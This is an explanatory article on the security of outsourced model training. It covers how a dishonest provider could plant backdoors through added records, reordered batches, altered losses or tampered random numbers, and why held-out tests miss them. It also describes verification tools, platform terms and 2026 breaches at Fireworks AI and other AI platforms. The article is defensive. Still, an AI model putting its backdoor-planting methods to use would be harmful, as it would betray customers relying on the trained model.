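# Training-as-a-service: security when someone else trains your model

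## What outsourced training is and where trust enters

In training-as-a-service, a customer supplies data or instructions and an outside provider trains a machine-learning model. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. Many organisations lack the hardware and staff for this work, so they hand it over and receive the finished model, or only access to it. The provider controls almost everything in between, and the customer sees little of it.

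The term "training-as-a-service" dates back to at least 2016, when Zhang, Feng and colleagues used it in *GaDei* for an IBM service that trained models to sort sentences into categories for thousands of companies. A typical job had fewer than 10,000 examples, and the customer expected an accurate model soon after uploading them. Few customers knew how to choose training settings, so the provider fixed them in advance for everyone. ModelScope (2026), a platform for sharing and running models, uses the same term for a service that leaves more to the customer. The service offers fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new data. The customer's program requests each training step over the network, and the customer receives an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the large model. In both services, training runs on machines the customer doesn't own. *Privacy-Enhanced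 Training-as-a-Service for On-Device Intelligence* (2024) outlines such a platform in five layers. The customer works only with the top layer, an interface that shows progress and performance figures, and the training runs two layers below it.

Machine-learning-as-a-service (MLaaS) is a broader term than training-as-a-service, and papers use it loosely. *VerIDeep* (2018) divides it into model training and model serving, which means running a finished model on inputs that customers send. In *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (2024), MLaaS customers submit data and get predictions without training anything. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) also starts from paid predictions, but it distinguishes models that a platform trains for itself from models that it trains for a third party. It adds that the third party cannot see into the training either.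 In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), MLaaS means outsourced training. A claim that MLaaS is secure may therefore not concern training.

### One job, from upload to delivery

Suppose a bank wants a classifier that labels each loan application "approve" or "refuse" (an example from Goldwasser and colleagues). The bank has records of past applications, each with the decision it now considers right, but it lacks suitable hardware to train the classifier.

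The bank first sets some records aside as a held-out test set, then uploads the rest along with instructions. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) assumes the fullest instructions, which cover the training procedure, the model's architecture (the layout of its layers), the settings and sometimes the starting weights. In the IBM version, the bank would send only the records.

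The provider's machines then load the starting weights and take a small batch of records. They compute the model's answers and measure how wrong these are with a formula known as the loss function. Then they shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. In symbols, one step of the simplest common method is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ)

where θₜ stands for the weights at step t, Bₜ for the batch, L for the loss and α for the learning rate, which sets the size of the shift. The symbol ∇ marks the gradient, the list of slopes that gives the direction. The machines repeat this step many times. One full pass through the records is an epoch, and from time to time the provider saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment.

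When training is finished, the provider usually either gives the customer the model or keeps it and answers queries online, according to a textbook from eCampusOntario. The bank runs its held-out test, likes the result and starts using the classifier. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "visibility gap" between the instructions given to the provider and the resulting model. With online delivery the gap never closes, because the bank never sees the weights.

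### What determines the finished model

The finished model depends only on the terms in the formula above and on how a machine evaluates that formula. A provider can alter any of these, and the bank would not notice most of these changes.

If the bank pays to have a strong existing model fine-tuned, the provider could use a weaker model's weights as the starting weights, θ₀, or switch to a cheaper model partway through. Jin and colleagues list both possibilities. If the strong model is proprietary, the bank has no copy to compare with.

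The data are an easier target. The provider could leave out half the records or add some, such as invented applications that deserve refusal but are labelled "approve" and share some odd detail. The bank's own copy stays clean, so inspecting it would not reveal the change. Even with a complete and unaltered set of records, the provider could do harm by changing the order of the batches. Jia and colleagues point out that an attacker can, in the limit, plant hidden behaviour just by reordering the training data, and Choi and Wu (2026) warn in their lecture notes, *Backdoors in ML Models*, that a changed order may make a model perform markedly worse. A log showing that the provider used every record once per epoch would not rule out reordering.

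*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) notes that a malicious trainer can replace the loss function with one that makes hidden behaviour easier to plant. Changes to the training settings can be less noticeable. A provider can save money by training for fewer epochs. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, a lower learning rate on doctored records could hide the result from a well-known detection method.

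Training software uses random numbers to choose starting weights and to shuffle records, and few customers would think to ask about them. Yet Goldwasser and colleagues describe a provider that runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, tampers only with the random numbers, and still keeps secret control over the model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes a construction in which the dishonest run differs from the honest one only in how the provider generates the random numbers for the model's first layer. Both results hold for particular families of models, not for everything a bank might order, but they show that requiring the provider to use the agreed code and data is not enough.

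The training code may come from a third party rather than the bank or the provider. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (2017) examines untrusted training code on a trustworthy platform, as in an online marketplace where outside developers offer training programs. The platform can block the program's network connections, but it must release the finished model, and *Chiron* (2018) mentions that someone can design a model to reveal its training data in response to certain queries.

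The hardware makes everything else harder to check. Jia and colleagues explain that hardware and compilers (the programs that translate code for a particular chip) add small numerical differences, so two honest runs of the same job can end with different weights. The bank therefore cannot check the work by having the job done twice and demanding identical files, and a dishonest provider might pass off its changes as noise. Attackers can also build backdoors into the hardware or the software beneath the training program, which Jia and colleagues mention but set aside. Finally, the provider holds the file after training ends, and Guo and colleagues cite attacks that edit the finished weights with no training involved.

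### Who might do the harm

Most papers assume a dishonest provider. In the bank example, the provider sells applicants advice on how to change a few digits of their form so that the classifier approves the loan. *Silenzio* (2025) assumes a milder kind of dishonesty, in which an "honest-but-curious" provider carries out the training exactly as agreed but tries to learn what it can from the data. This distinction matters when reading security claims, because *Silenzio* encrypts the data and the weights during training but, by its own account, offers no protection against a provider that departs from the procedure.

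Even if the company is honest, one of its employees may not be. Jin and colleagues imagine an employee who adds doctored examples to the training set and removes them after the run, so anyone who later inspects the stored data finds nothing wrong. A contract gives the bank little help here, since the company may know no more about the tampering than the bank does.

Outsiders can break in, and some may already have an account on the platform. ModelScope's *Multi-Tenancy Training* (2026) describes several customers training at once on one shared base model, each with separate adapter weights, and promises "complete isolation" between them. The bank has to trust this promise too. The platform also has to guard against its customers. For security reasons, ModelScope requires approval before customers can use their own loss functions. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026)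 lists the boundary between customers as one of five trust boundaries in a language-model service. The attacks it places there concern shared serving systems, where one customer's waiting times can reveal something about another's requests, so they are not evidence about training.

The bank can receive a bad model even if nobody means it harm. Jin and colleagues give the example of a customer who pays for three epochs over 100,000 records and gets one epoch over 50,000, a sixth of the work. The resulting model might pass a rough check but do worse on unusual cases. A provider could do this deliberately to cut costs, or a software fault could cause it by accident, and the bank would see the same thing either way. This example, like the others in their list, is hypothetical, so it shows what the arrangement permits but not how often it happens.

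The technical literature classifies attackers more by access than by motive. A dataset-level attacker, such as someone who slips false records into the bank's files before the upload, can alter some of the training data but not the training procedure. A training-level attacker can alter the data, code, random numbers and weights while training runs. A provider that chooses to attack is a training-level attacker. An employee or intruder could be either, depending on which systems they can reach.

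Much of the research on defences assumes an attacker weaker than a malicious provider, so its results do not carry over to outsourced training. Choi and Wu define data poisoning as an attack that corrupts at most a fixed fraction of the training records. A provider has no such limit, because it need not show anyone what data it used. Some defences search the training set for suspicious records, but Jia and colleagues rule these out for outsourced training because the customer cannot trust that the data it is shown are the data used to train the model. Even papers that mention outsourcing may assume a weaker attacker. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) includes a customer who hands clean data to a malicious trainer, but the attacker in its threat model only mislabels some examples and otherwise trains in the standard way. A provider could carry out any attack that works under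 such limits, but a defence that works under them may fail when the provider uses its other powers.

### What is at stake, and why a good test score does not settle it

The bank could lose three things: control over the model's behaviour, the secrecy of its customers' records, and the service it paid for. Researchers have studied the third much less than the first. Zhou and colleagues coded 120 studies of language-model services and found that 44.2% dealt with the integrity of the model's behaviour. Only 13.3% dealt with whether customers get the service they pay for, with availability and cost, or with accountability. The 44.2% is, if anything, too low, because they included only a representative sample of the work on behaviour. Their collection covers language-model services in general, so it is a rough guide to research on training.

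A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only on inputs chosen by whoever planted it. The trigger is the feature of an input that activates the backdoor. For the loan classifier, the trigger could be that the stated income, savings and requested amount each end in a particular pair of digits. An applicant who knows the pairs can activate the backdoor by changing each figure by less than 100 pounds.

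Two numbers measure how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model handles correctly. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. Guo and colleagues add that the second measure should leave out inputs that already belong in the attacker's chosen category. For the bank, this means adding the trigger to applications that deserve refusal and counting the approvals. Sound applications would be approved even without a backdoor, so including them would inflate the rate. An attacker wants high clean accuracy so that the bank accepts the model, and a high attack success rate so that the backdoor is useful.

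The held-out test measures clean accuracy well. If the classifier is right on 95% of 10,000 randomly chosen applications, its true accuracy is almost certainly within about half a percentage point of that. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that a provider would find it hard to lie about this number.

The backdoor is another matter. If final digits were evenly spread, three particular pairs would occur together in one application out of a million. The chance that 10,000 random test applications include at least one such case is

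1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995

or about 1%. For a 95% chance the bank would need some three million test applications. And a single hit would not help much. A classifier with 95% accuracy makes about 500 mistakes on 10,000 applications, and one wrongly approved loan would sit among them with nothing to mark it out. The applicant who bought the digits, meanwhile, does not draw at random. The trigger can be as rare as the attacker likes in ordinary business and still turn up in every fraudulent application.

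More testing of the same kind therefore helps the bank very little. If the provider offers the model only as an online service, the bank is in an even worse position, because it must send its test applications to the party it is testing. Jin and colleagues point out that such a provider may also run a different model from the one the customer believes it is using.

### Evidence about the run itself

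The bank could instead ask for evidence of how the provider produced the model. *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2023) includes such evidence in its definition of secure outsourced training, under which the customer receives an encrypted model and a proof that the program was run honestly. Proposals of this type use four tools.

A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, that binds its sender to some data without revealing the data. If the provider sends the bank a commitment to each checkpoint during the run, the bank can tell if the provider later presents a different checkpoint, because the fingerprints won't match.

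A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's operator. The provider's machine could process the bank's records there unencrypted, but the provider could not read the records or change the program processing them.

Remote attestation is a hardware-signed statement of which software a distant TEE is running. The bank would check this statement against the program it had agreed to before sending its records.

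A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing anything else about it. A provider could use one to show that it trained the delivered model using the agreed procedure and the committed data, while keeping the weights secret.

All of these hold the provider to an agreement, so the protection they give depends heavily on what the agreement covers. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a proof of correct training must extend to the random numbers. Either the customer supplies them, the provider proves that it drew them properly, or several parties generate them together. They consider the problem much harder when the provider contributes expertise as well as machines. The IBM service provided both. A bank that leaves every setting to the provider can at best learn that the provider used the settings the provider itself chose.

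## What training services show, log and promise their customers

How much a customer leaves to the provider depends on the kind of service it buys. The bank from the loan example could rent bare machines, give its own program to a platform that runs it, call individual training operations over the network, or upload a file and let the provider do the rest. All four can produce a loan classifier, but they differ in what the bank decides, what it sees during the run and what it keeps when the service ends.

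### Four arrangements

A bank that rents a machine installs its own software and starts the run itself, so it can log every batch and copy the weights wherever it likes. The rental firm records much less. Thunder Compute, which rents out graphics processors, offers an audit log of actions by members of the customer's organisation. Each entry gives the actor, the event, the time and some details, so the log shows who used the account but not what the machine computed.

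Amazon SageMaker and Google Vertex AI run the machines for the customer. The customer packs its training program, with everything the program needs to run, into a container and tells the platform where the data are. The platform starts the machines, runs the container and puts the finished weights in the customer's cloud storage. It also logs the program's printed output and the customer's requests. A customer who picks one of SageMaker's ready-made algorithms doesn't control the training code.

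Tinker splits the work more finely. As with ModelScope's service, the customer's program directs each step and the provider's machines do the heavy arithmetic. Thinking Machines Lab launched Tinker in October 2025 and, according to its *Tinker* announcement, opened it to everyone that December. Other companies have adopted the same design. Fireworks AI's *Loss Functions* describes calls with the same names, and Together AI promises compatibility with Tinker in its *Client SDK Overview*. A bank could probably send one training program to two such providers with little rewriting, which would help with checks that compare two runs.

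OpenAI's fine-tuning service gives customers the least access. The bank uploads a file of examples and chooses a base model and a few settings. It later gets the name of a tuned model that it can query, but it never receives the weights.

| | Rented machine | Managed job (SageMaker, Vertex AI) | Single operations (Tinker) | Closed fine-tuning (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Customer | Customer | Customer writes the loop, provider the gradient and update code | Provider |
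| Data order | Customer | Customer | Customer | Provider |
| Loss | Customer | Customer | Customer | Provider, within the method the customer picks |
| Random numbers | Customer's program | Customer's program | Customer for shuffling, provider for the adapter's starting weights | Provider, which reports a seed |
| Logs | Whatever the customer's program writes, plus account events | Program output and a record of requests | Results of each call, plus an audit log | Job status, loss and accuracy, plus an audit log of account actions |
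| Weights exportable | Yes | Yes | Yes, for open models | No |

The table shows who makes the decisions if everyone keeps to the agreement. But in all four arrangements, the provider owns the hardware and has the technical means to override the customer's choices.

### Tinker's four functions

Tinker trains language models, so the bank would teach a model to read an application and continue the text with "approve" or "refuse". Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

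The bank's program runs on an ordinary computer. It picks a batch of applications and sends it to the provider with the function forward_backward. The provider runs the batch through the model, measures the loss and computes the gradient, the term ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ) in the training formula. For labelled examples, Tinker's standard loss is

L = −Σ wᵢ log p(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the token that should come next, p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave it, and wᵢ is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for the rest. Here only the decision counts. If the right answer is "refuse" and the model gives it a probability of 80%, the loss is about 0.22. At 10% it is about 2.3.

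The bank then calls optim_step, and the provider uses the gradient to update the weights at a learning rate the bank sets. Gradients accumulate, so the bank can call forward_backward several times before one optim_step. It can call sample to get text from the model and test the classifier partway through training. It can also call save_state to save a checkpoint, which holds the weights and the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, so that training can resume later.

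Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes the result as a loop that stays under the customer's control, which is accurate for the loop itself. Every step starts with a request from the bank, so the provider can't accidentally run one epoch when the bank ordered three, or shuffle the records differently.

The gradient computation, however, happens entirely on the provider's machines. In its 2025 *TINKER DOCUMENTATION*, Thinking Machines Lab promises "doing the exact computation you specified", and the customer has to take that on trust. If the provider added invented applications, B′, to each batch, it would update the weights with ∇L(θₜ; Bₜ) + ∇L(θₜ; B′) and still return correct loss figures for the bank's own batch, Bₜ. The bank would see the loss fall much as it expected.

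Thinking Machines Lab's documents differ on what forward_backward returns. The 2025 documentation lists the log-probabilities of the tokens and the total loss. The *TrainingClient* reference, from late 2026, adds the gradients, although its examples read only the loss. Even if the bank received the gradients, it would have to run the model itself to check them, and it lacks the hardware to do that. It would also need evidence that optim_step used the same gradients.

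A customer with an unusual loss function can keep the formula on its own computer. The chain rule from calculus makes this possible:

∇L = Σ (∂L/∂log pᵢ) ∇log pᵢ

The first factor is how much the loss changes when the log-probability of token i changes. The bank can compute it from the log-probabilities the provider returns, without knowing the model's weights. Only the second factor has to be computed with the model. In Tinker, splitting the computation this way requires an additional pass through the model. The split keeps the bank's formula private, but the provider still sees the applications. The provider also doesn't have to run untrusted code, which may be why ModelScope requires approval for custom losses.

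The customer and the provider each supply some of the random numbers. The bank's program shuffles the records, but in the company's example the customer starts a run by naming only a base model, so the adapter's starting weights come from the provider's side. That gap is worth closing given the results of Goldwasser and colleagues on tampered random numbers, though those results do not cover language-model adapters.

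### What a customer can take away from Tinker

Tinker trains an adapter and leaves the base model alone. The method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices to each large matrix of weights it modifies. Thinking Machines Lab gives the formula for merging them:

W_merged = W_base + BA · (alpha / rank)

W_base is the original matrix, B and A are the thin ones, rank is their narrow dimension and alpha is a scaling factor. With a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, training adjusts about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

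This arrangement gives the bank some protection when the base model is public, because the bank can download the base model from its publisher, download the adapter from Tinker and merge them itself. Any changes the provider made are then confined to the adapter. If the provider had secretly trained the adapter on a weaker model, it would probably fit the public model badly or not at all. The adapter could still contain a backdoor, but the bank can examine the weights and run tests in private, which a customer of a closed service cannot do.

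According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints* guide, the download function accepts only checkpoints that the customer saved in the export format. It rejects those made with save_state, which hold the optimiser's running averages. Nobody can exactly repeat a step from the middle of a run without those averages, so the bank can export what it needs to use the model but not everything it would need to recheck the training.

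The platform can also change during a customer's training run. In *One Year of Tinker*, the company reports that it installs updates without pausing runs and has twice moved the service to newer chips with no downtime. A long run may therefore start on one version of the software and finish on another, and anyone who later tries to reproduce it would need to know when the software changed.

In October 2026 Thinking Machines Lab listed the controls it had added for companies. Customers can divide their organisation into projects open only to members, give each user a role and require single sign-on. Administrators can manage resources programmatically and read an audit log. The company also offers encryption and a private network connection, and promises never to train on customers' content.

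Most of these controls protect the bank from outsiders and from its own staff. Thinking Machines Lab's *Data Model & Permissions* guide describes fine-grained internal rules. Only the person who started a session can run training steps in it, and a user with the "sampler" role can query a finished model without seeing how colleagues made it. But by default, the whole organisation can read and write to any run that nobody has assigned to a project. The roles don't limit what the provider's engineers can do.

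### What OpenAI's customers see

According to OpenAI's *Jobs* reference, the record OpenAI returns for each fine-tuning job includes the training file's identifier, the base model, the status and a list of events. For ordinary supervised jobs, it also includes the batch size, learning-rate multiplier and number of epochs, all of which the customer can leave on "auto". The customer can see the loss and accuracy at each checkpoint. OpenAI provides the checkpoints' names but no API call for downloading them.

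Two entries in the record are less useful as evidence than they look. The first is the seed, the number from which software generates its random numbers. It would help someone repeat the run if they also had the training code and the base model's weights, but OpenAI's customers have neither. The second is the number of billable tokens that the job processed. A bank could multiply the tokens in its file by the number of epochs and compare the result with that number. This would catch a software fault that cut the job short, provided the software still counted correctly, but not a provider that did a sixth of the work and reported the full amount.

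OpenAI's audit log adds little about training. The May 2026 version of the *Audit Logs* reference lists 51 types of event, such as logins, new access keys and role changes. Two concern permission to use a fine-tuned checkpoint, but none covers starting or running a fine-tuning job.

### When the provider ends the service

A customer can lose control of a model without any attack. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide announces that the company is winding down its fine-tuning platform. On 7 May 2026, OpenAI closed the self-serve version to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there, and on 2 July to those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs.

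Existing tuned models keep working after that, but only until OpenAI shuts down their base models. It will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" versions of both on 14 January 2027, along with every model customers tuned from them. A bank with a loan classifier tuned from GPT-4.1 would lose it eight days after new training ends. OpenAI recommends a newer general model as the replacement. The bank would have to run its loan decisions on a model that was never trained on its records, or start again with another provider.

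OpenAI announced the January shutdown on 14 October 2026, three months ahead. Its published policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster shutdown. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a model running after its shutdown date.

The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* list scheduled tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for removal on 23 October 2026. When the company replaced its first fine-tuning interface, it gave customers from August 2023 to January 2024 before they lost access to models tuned through it and had to train new ones.

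When the bank loses the service, it also loses evidence. Suppose a refused applicant complains in March 2027, or an investigator suspects that someone sold a trigger. The bank may still have its training file and its old decisions, but it can no longer run a test application through the model. If it had exported the weights, it could still run the same model years later.

Tinker's customers face a milder version of this risk. Under Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026), either side can end the agreement at any time. The company then makes reasonable efforts to keep stored content available for export for 30 days, unless it ended the agreement because the customer broke it. The right to export covers certain open models. The company keeps the weights of its own models unless it agrees otherwise in writing.

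### What logs, certificates and contracts attest

An audit log is good evidence of what people did. If someone at the bank lets an outsider use a tuned model, the log may show whose account was used to grant access. The log is much weaker evidence of what happened during a training run, because it records requests and settings and the provider writes it. A provider that secretly added records to a batch would have no reason to log that it had done so.

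A log can cover the provider's own staff. Anthropic's activity feed for business customers records when an employee accesses customer data for a permitted reason. The feed isn't part of a training service, and customers still rely on Anthropic to fill it in honestly. But a training provider could offer a similar log, which would help against a dishonest employee at an otherwise honest company.

Security certificates are stronger evidence in one respect, because an outsider does the checking. For a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor examines a company's controls, such as whether former employees lose their access. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate confirms that a company has a working system for managing information security. Both give the bank some reason to think that intruders and rogue employees would struggle to do harm. But neither requires an auditor to repeat the bank's training job,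 so a certified provider could still deliver a model trained on only half the records.

Under Tinker's standard terms, the customer bears most of the cost if something goes wrong. Thinking Machines Lab provides the service "as is" and accepts no liability in connection with creating fine-tuned models. It caps its total liability at $100 or the customer's fees for the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. The cap does not apply to fraud, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so a provider that deliberately planted a backdoor could not rely on it. But the bank would have to prove that the provider acted deliberately, and neither the logs nor the certificate would help it prove that.

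The company may also monitor customers' content, including by manual review. It forbids customers from reverse engineering the service or using it for benchmarking, which could discourage them from testing how faithfully the platform trains. It also forbids uploading financial information, so under the standard terms of January 2026 the bank could not send its loan records at all. Large customers can negotiate an enterprise agreement that overrides these terms, and the bank seems to need one.

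### Signatures and bills of materials

Model signing protects the model on its way from the provider to the bank. The provider hashes each file in the model and signs a list of the hashes with a private key. The bank recomputes the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has altered even one weight since the signing, the hashes won't match.

A valid signature shows who delivered the file and that it is unaltered, but not how the model was trained. A provider that planted a backdoor would sign the model like any other, and the signature would still be valid. The provider could also sign a description of the training, which might be useful in court, but the signature would only prove who wrote the description.

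Tinker's customers download exported weights through "signed" web addresses. A signed address gives temporary permission to download a file, but it doesn't verify the file's contents. The bank can also have Tinker encrypt the export to the bank's own key. That keeps others from reading the file in storage, but it doesn't restrict the provider, which had the weights before encrypting them.

A model's bill of materials can list the base model, datasets and software versions used to make it, and two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, support such entries. If researchers later find a backdoor in a public base model, the bank can check whether its classifier was built on that model. However, the supplier fills in the list, so the invented applications would be missing from it, and even an accurate list leaves out the order of the training batches.

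### What the law requires

European law comes closest to giving the bank a claim to more. The EU's AI Act classifies software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires the maker of such a system and any company that supplies services for it to specify, in a written agreement, the information and technical access the maker needs to meet its own duties. Under the Act, the bank would be the "provider" of the system and the training company a third party. Once the high-risk rules apply, the bank can cite this duty in negotiations. The article that sets out the duty does not mention checkpoints, random numbers or any other particular evidence of a training run.

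Older EU laws already give customers some audit rights. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force for banks since January 2025, requires contracts for technology that supports critical or important functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit. Data protection law requires a company that processes personal data for someone else to show that it followed the rules and to allow audits. Either could allow the bank's inspectors to audit the provider. But they could examine only the records the provider kept, and these laws don't require it to keep a record of the order of the batches.

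In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies published guidance on AI data security. It recommends using digital signatures and carefully tracking where data came from, but providers are not required to follow it.

Much other regulation covers security flaws rather than the training itself. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which will be enforced from 2027, will require makers of digital products to build in security and give people a way to report vulnerabilities. *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, a policy brief from the US think tank Atlantic Council, finds that cloud companies do not fully disclose flaws in their services when customers don't need to do anything to fix them. In 2024 Microsoft and Google promised to publish identifiers for critical flaws, but each company decides for itself which flaws are critical.

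None of these rules specifies a record of the training run that a provider must hand over. A bank that wants the batch order, the random numbers and the checkpoints with the optimiser's state has to ask for them in the contract before the run begins, because the provider may no longer have them afterwards.

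## Incidents and disclosed flaws on training platforms

In October 2026 intruders twice broke into systems used by Fireworks AI, which trains and runs open models for more than 10,000 customers. They stole customers' data and gained access to unfinished models. This is probably the clearest public example of what an outsider can reach inside a training provider. Other weaknesses became public because researchers found them and the provider fixed them. Those cases show that an attack was possible but are not evidence that anyone carried one out.

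### Fireworks AI, October 2026

Fireworks discovered on 6 October that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Three days later, it reported in its first bulletin that the intruder had reached environment variables for evaluation jobs in a limited number of accounts. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it starts, which often include passwords and access keys. According to the news site Infobae, Fireworks had at that point found no evidence of access to models, training data or queries.

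The fine-tuning service includes evaluation jobs, in which a program called an evaluator scores a model's answers. The evaluator may need a key to use another company's model. Fireworks AI explains in its documentation that customers can store such secrets on the platform, which passes them to the evaluator as environment variables. The intruder seems to have read secrets stored this way.

In an update on 9 November, Fireworks said the early October intrusion had also affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The incomplete models were presumably checkpoints from unfinished training runs. A bank that had uploaded loan records to train a classifier, for example, could have lost both the records and the partly trained model. The difference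 between the two bulletins is a reason to treat early reassurances with caution, since investigators who have found no evidence after three days may not have looked everywhere yet.

The update also disclosed a second intrusion. On 23 October attackers compromised an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and the next day they used it to reach those machines and run their own program. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, lists billing records and datasets among the things they reached. Claims Journal cites an unnamed person who spoke of tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data. Customers had contracts with Fireworks and may never have heard of the company that owned the machines.

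Fireworks found no impact on its Training SDK, which lets customers direct training from their own programs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026). This is likely because the tool keeps no customer data by default, as 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026) reports. Fireworks temporarily disabled self-service uploads and downloads of training datasets and moved some training jobs to an isolated environment. If a provider actually discards each batch after use, an intruder has less to steal, but can still tamper with the training step itself.

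### How the damage reached customers

Uber had set up a cloud storage area for Fireworks, and Uber's security team monitored it. On 7 October the intruder entered with the provider's credentials and took images of driver's licences, along with names, addresses and dates of birth. Uber's alerts did not go off because the credentials were valid. State filings show at least 16,236 affected drivers, according to ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*, while the Russian business magazine Инк reports that Uber is notifying nearly 150,000.

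Uber's experience suggests that keeping loan records in the bank's own storage and lending the provider a key protects them less than the bank might expect. Anyone who steals the key can read whatever the provider could read.

Notion, which makes workplace software, took several days to learn which of its data an intruder had taken from Fireworks AI. According to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*, Fireworks notified Notion on 2 November, and at first it seemed that the intruder had reached only synthetic test data. Notion cut its connection to Fireworks the next morning. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the data might include real customer records, and the two companies had a final list only on 8 November, about two weeks after the second intrusion. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the intruder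 obtained chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Notion used Fireworks to classify chats and run models, not to train models, but a training customer would also depend on the provider to find out what had been taken.

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, traced the attack to an access key that it had given Fireworks, according to a statement of 13 November reported by Инк. The intruder found more credentials among the exposed information and used them to publish a malicious extension. Infobae describes it as a tampered version of the extension for Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, and reports Cursor's estimate that at most 5,000 users were affected. The intruder changed software rather than a model, but someone with similar access to a store of model weights could have replaced the weights.

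None of these accounts reports a change to a customer's model or training run, perhaps because the likely motive was to resell access to models. Fireworks blames a criminal group that steals and resells such access, a practice known as LLMjacking, though Bot Mutiny notes that this attribution is the company's own. The trade is lucrative. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes a resale service that offers the most advanced models for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a legitimate subscription. One thief who supplied the service ran up nearly a million dollars in charges to a victim in less than eight hours.

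Criminals can sell a stolen key the same day, but a backdoor in a loan classifier earns them nothing until the bank starts using the classifier and they find dishonest applicants. Thieves who want money quickly have little reason to alter the weights, so the lack of altered models is weak evidence that they couldn't have altered any.

### The wider wave

Fireworks was one of many victims that autumn. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, counted nine platforms for AI developers that disclosed incidents in October. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) found no single flaw that linked them. The attacks all targeted stored secrets, especially keys to AI models.

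Wiz had expanded its list to 15 entries by the time iTnews published *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. On 23 November, *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reported that companies had disclosed twenty more related incidents since the original nine. If the twenty include the later additions to the list, the total is 29. Wiz sells protection against such attacks and so has an interest in raising concern about them, but the count is based on what the victims disclosed.

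| Platform | Date in 2026 | Way in, as the company described it | Reported consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeabur | 14 October | Stolen credentials | The company is closing down |
| Lightning AI | 15 October | Stolen credentials | No details in Wiz's account |
| OpenCode | 16–17 October | An old system | Exposed keys, and bills of up to thousands of dollars for some users |
| Railway | 20 October | A flaw in its build system | Stolen secrets from up to 1.85% of workspaces |
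| Warp | 23 October | An outside supplier | Exposed logs of AI agents and data on users |
| Brev (Nvidia) | 4–20 October | No details in Wiz's account | Possible exposure of keys to customers' machines |

Most companies on the list host applications or sell programming tools, so 29 is not a count of compromised training providers. Brev is more relevant because it rents out GPU machines. Someone who can log in to a customer's machine during training has all the access a training-level attacker needs. The report that Read and McCarthy cite on Brev describes 16 days of unauthorised activity but no evidence of misuse.

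Railway, which hosts applications, has published an account of an attack that exploited a series of weaknesses. The intruder used a previously unknown flaw in the system that builds customers' software to obtain a credential meant for minor tasks. Another internal system's checks on that credential were too loose, which let the intruder copy Railway's source code. The code helped the intruder find a faulty permission that gave access to the means to decrypt stored secrets from about 100,000 workspaces. Railway evicted the intruder on 21 October, the day after the attack began, but estimates that thieves ran up $740,000 in charges on its customers' keys.

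A training provider has build systems and internal credentials too. If an intruder changed the program that runs every customer's training job, each customer could receive a tampered model even if nobody had touched that customer's data. McCarthy and Ramati describe an attack on an unnamed victim that began with a stolen login to a code repository and ended with full control of a computing cluster. On a training cluster, that control would let an attacker interfere with any job.

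Customers that wait for the provider's notice before cancelling their keys may well be too late. Read and McCarthy traced two stolen company keys to one of the October breaches, and in both cases somebody tested the key within 30 minutes of the reported theft. Heavy use of the first key began four days later and came to about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. Fireworks notified Notion nine days after the second intrusion.

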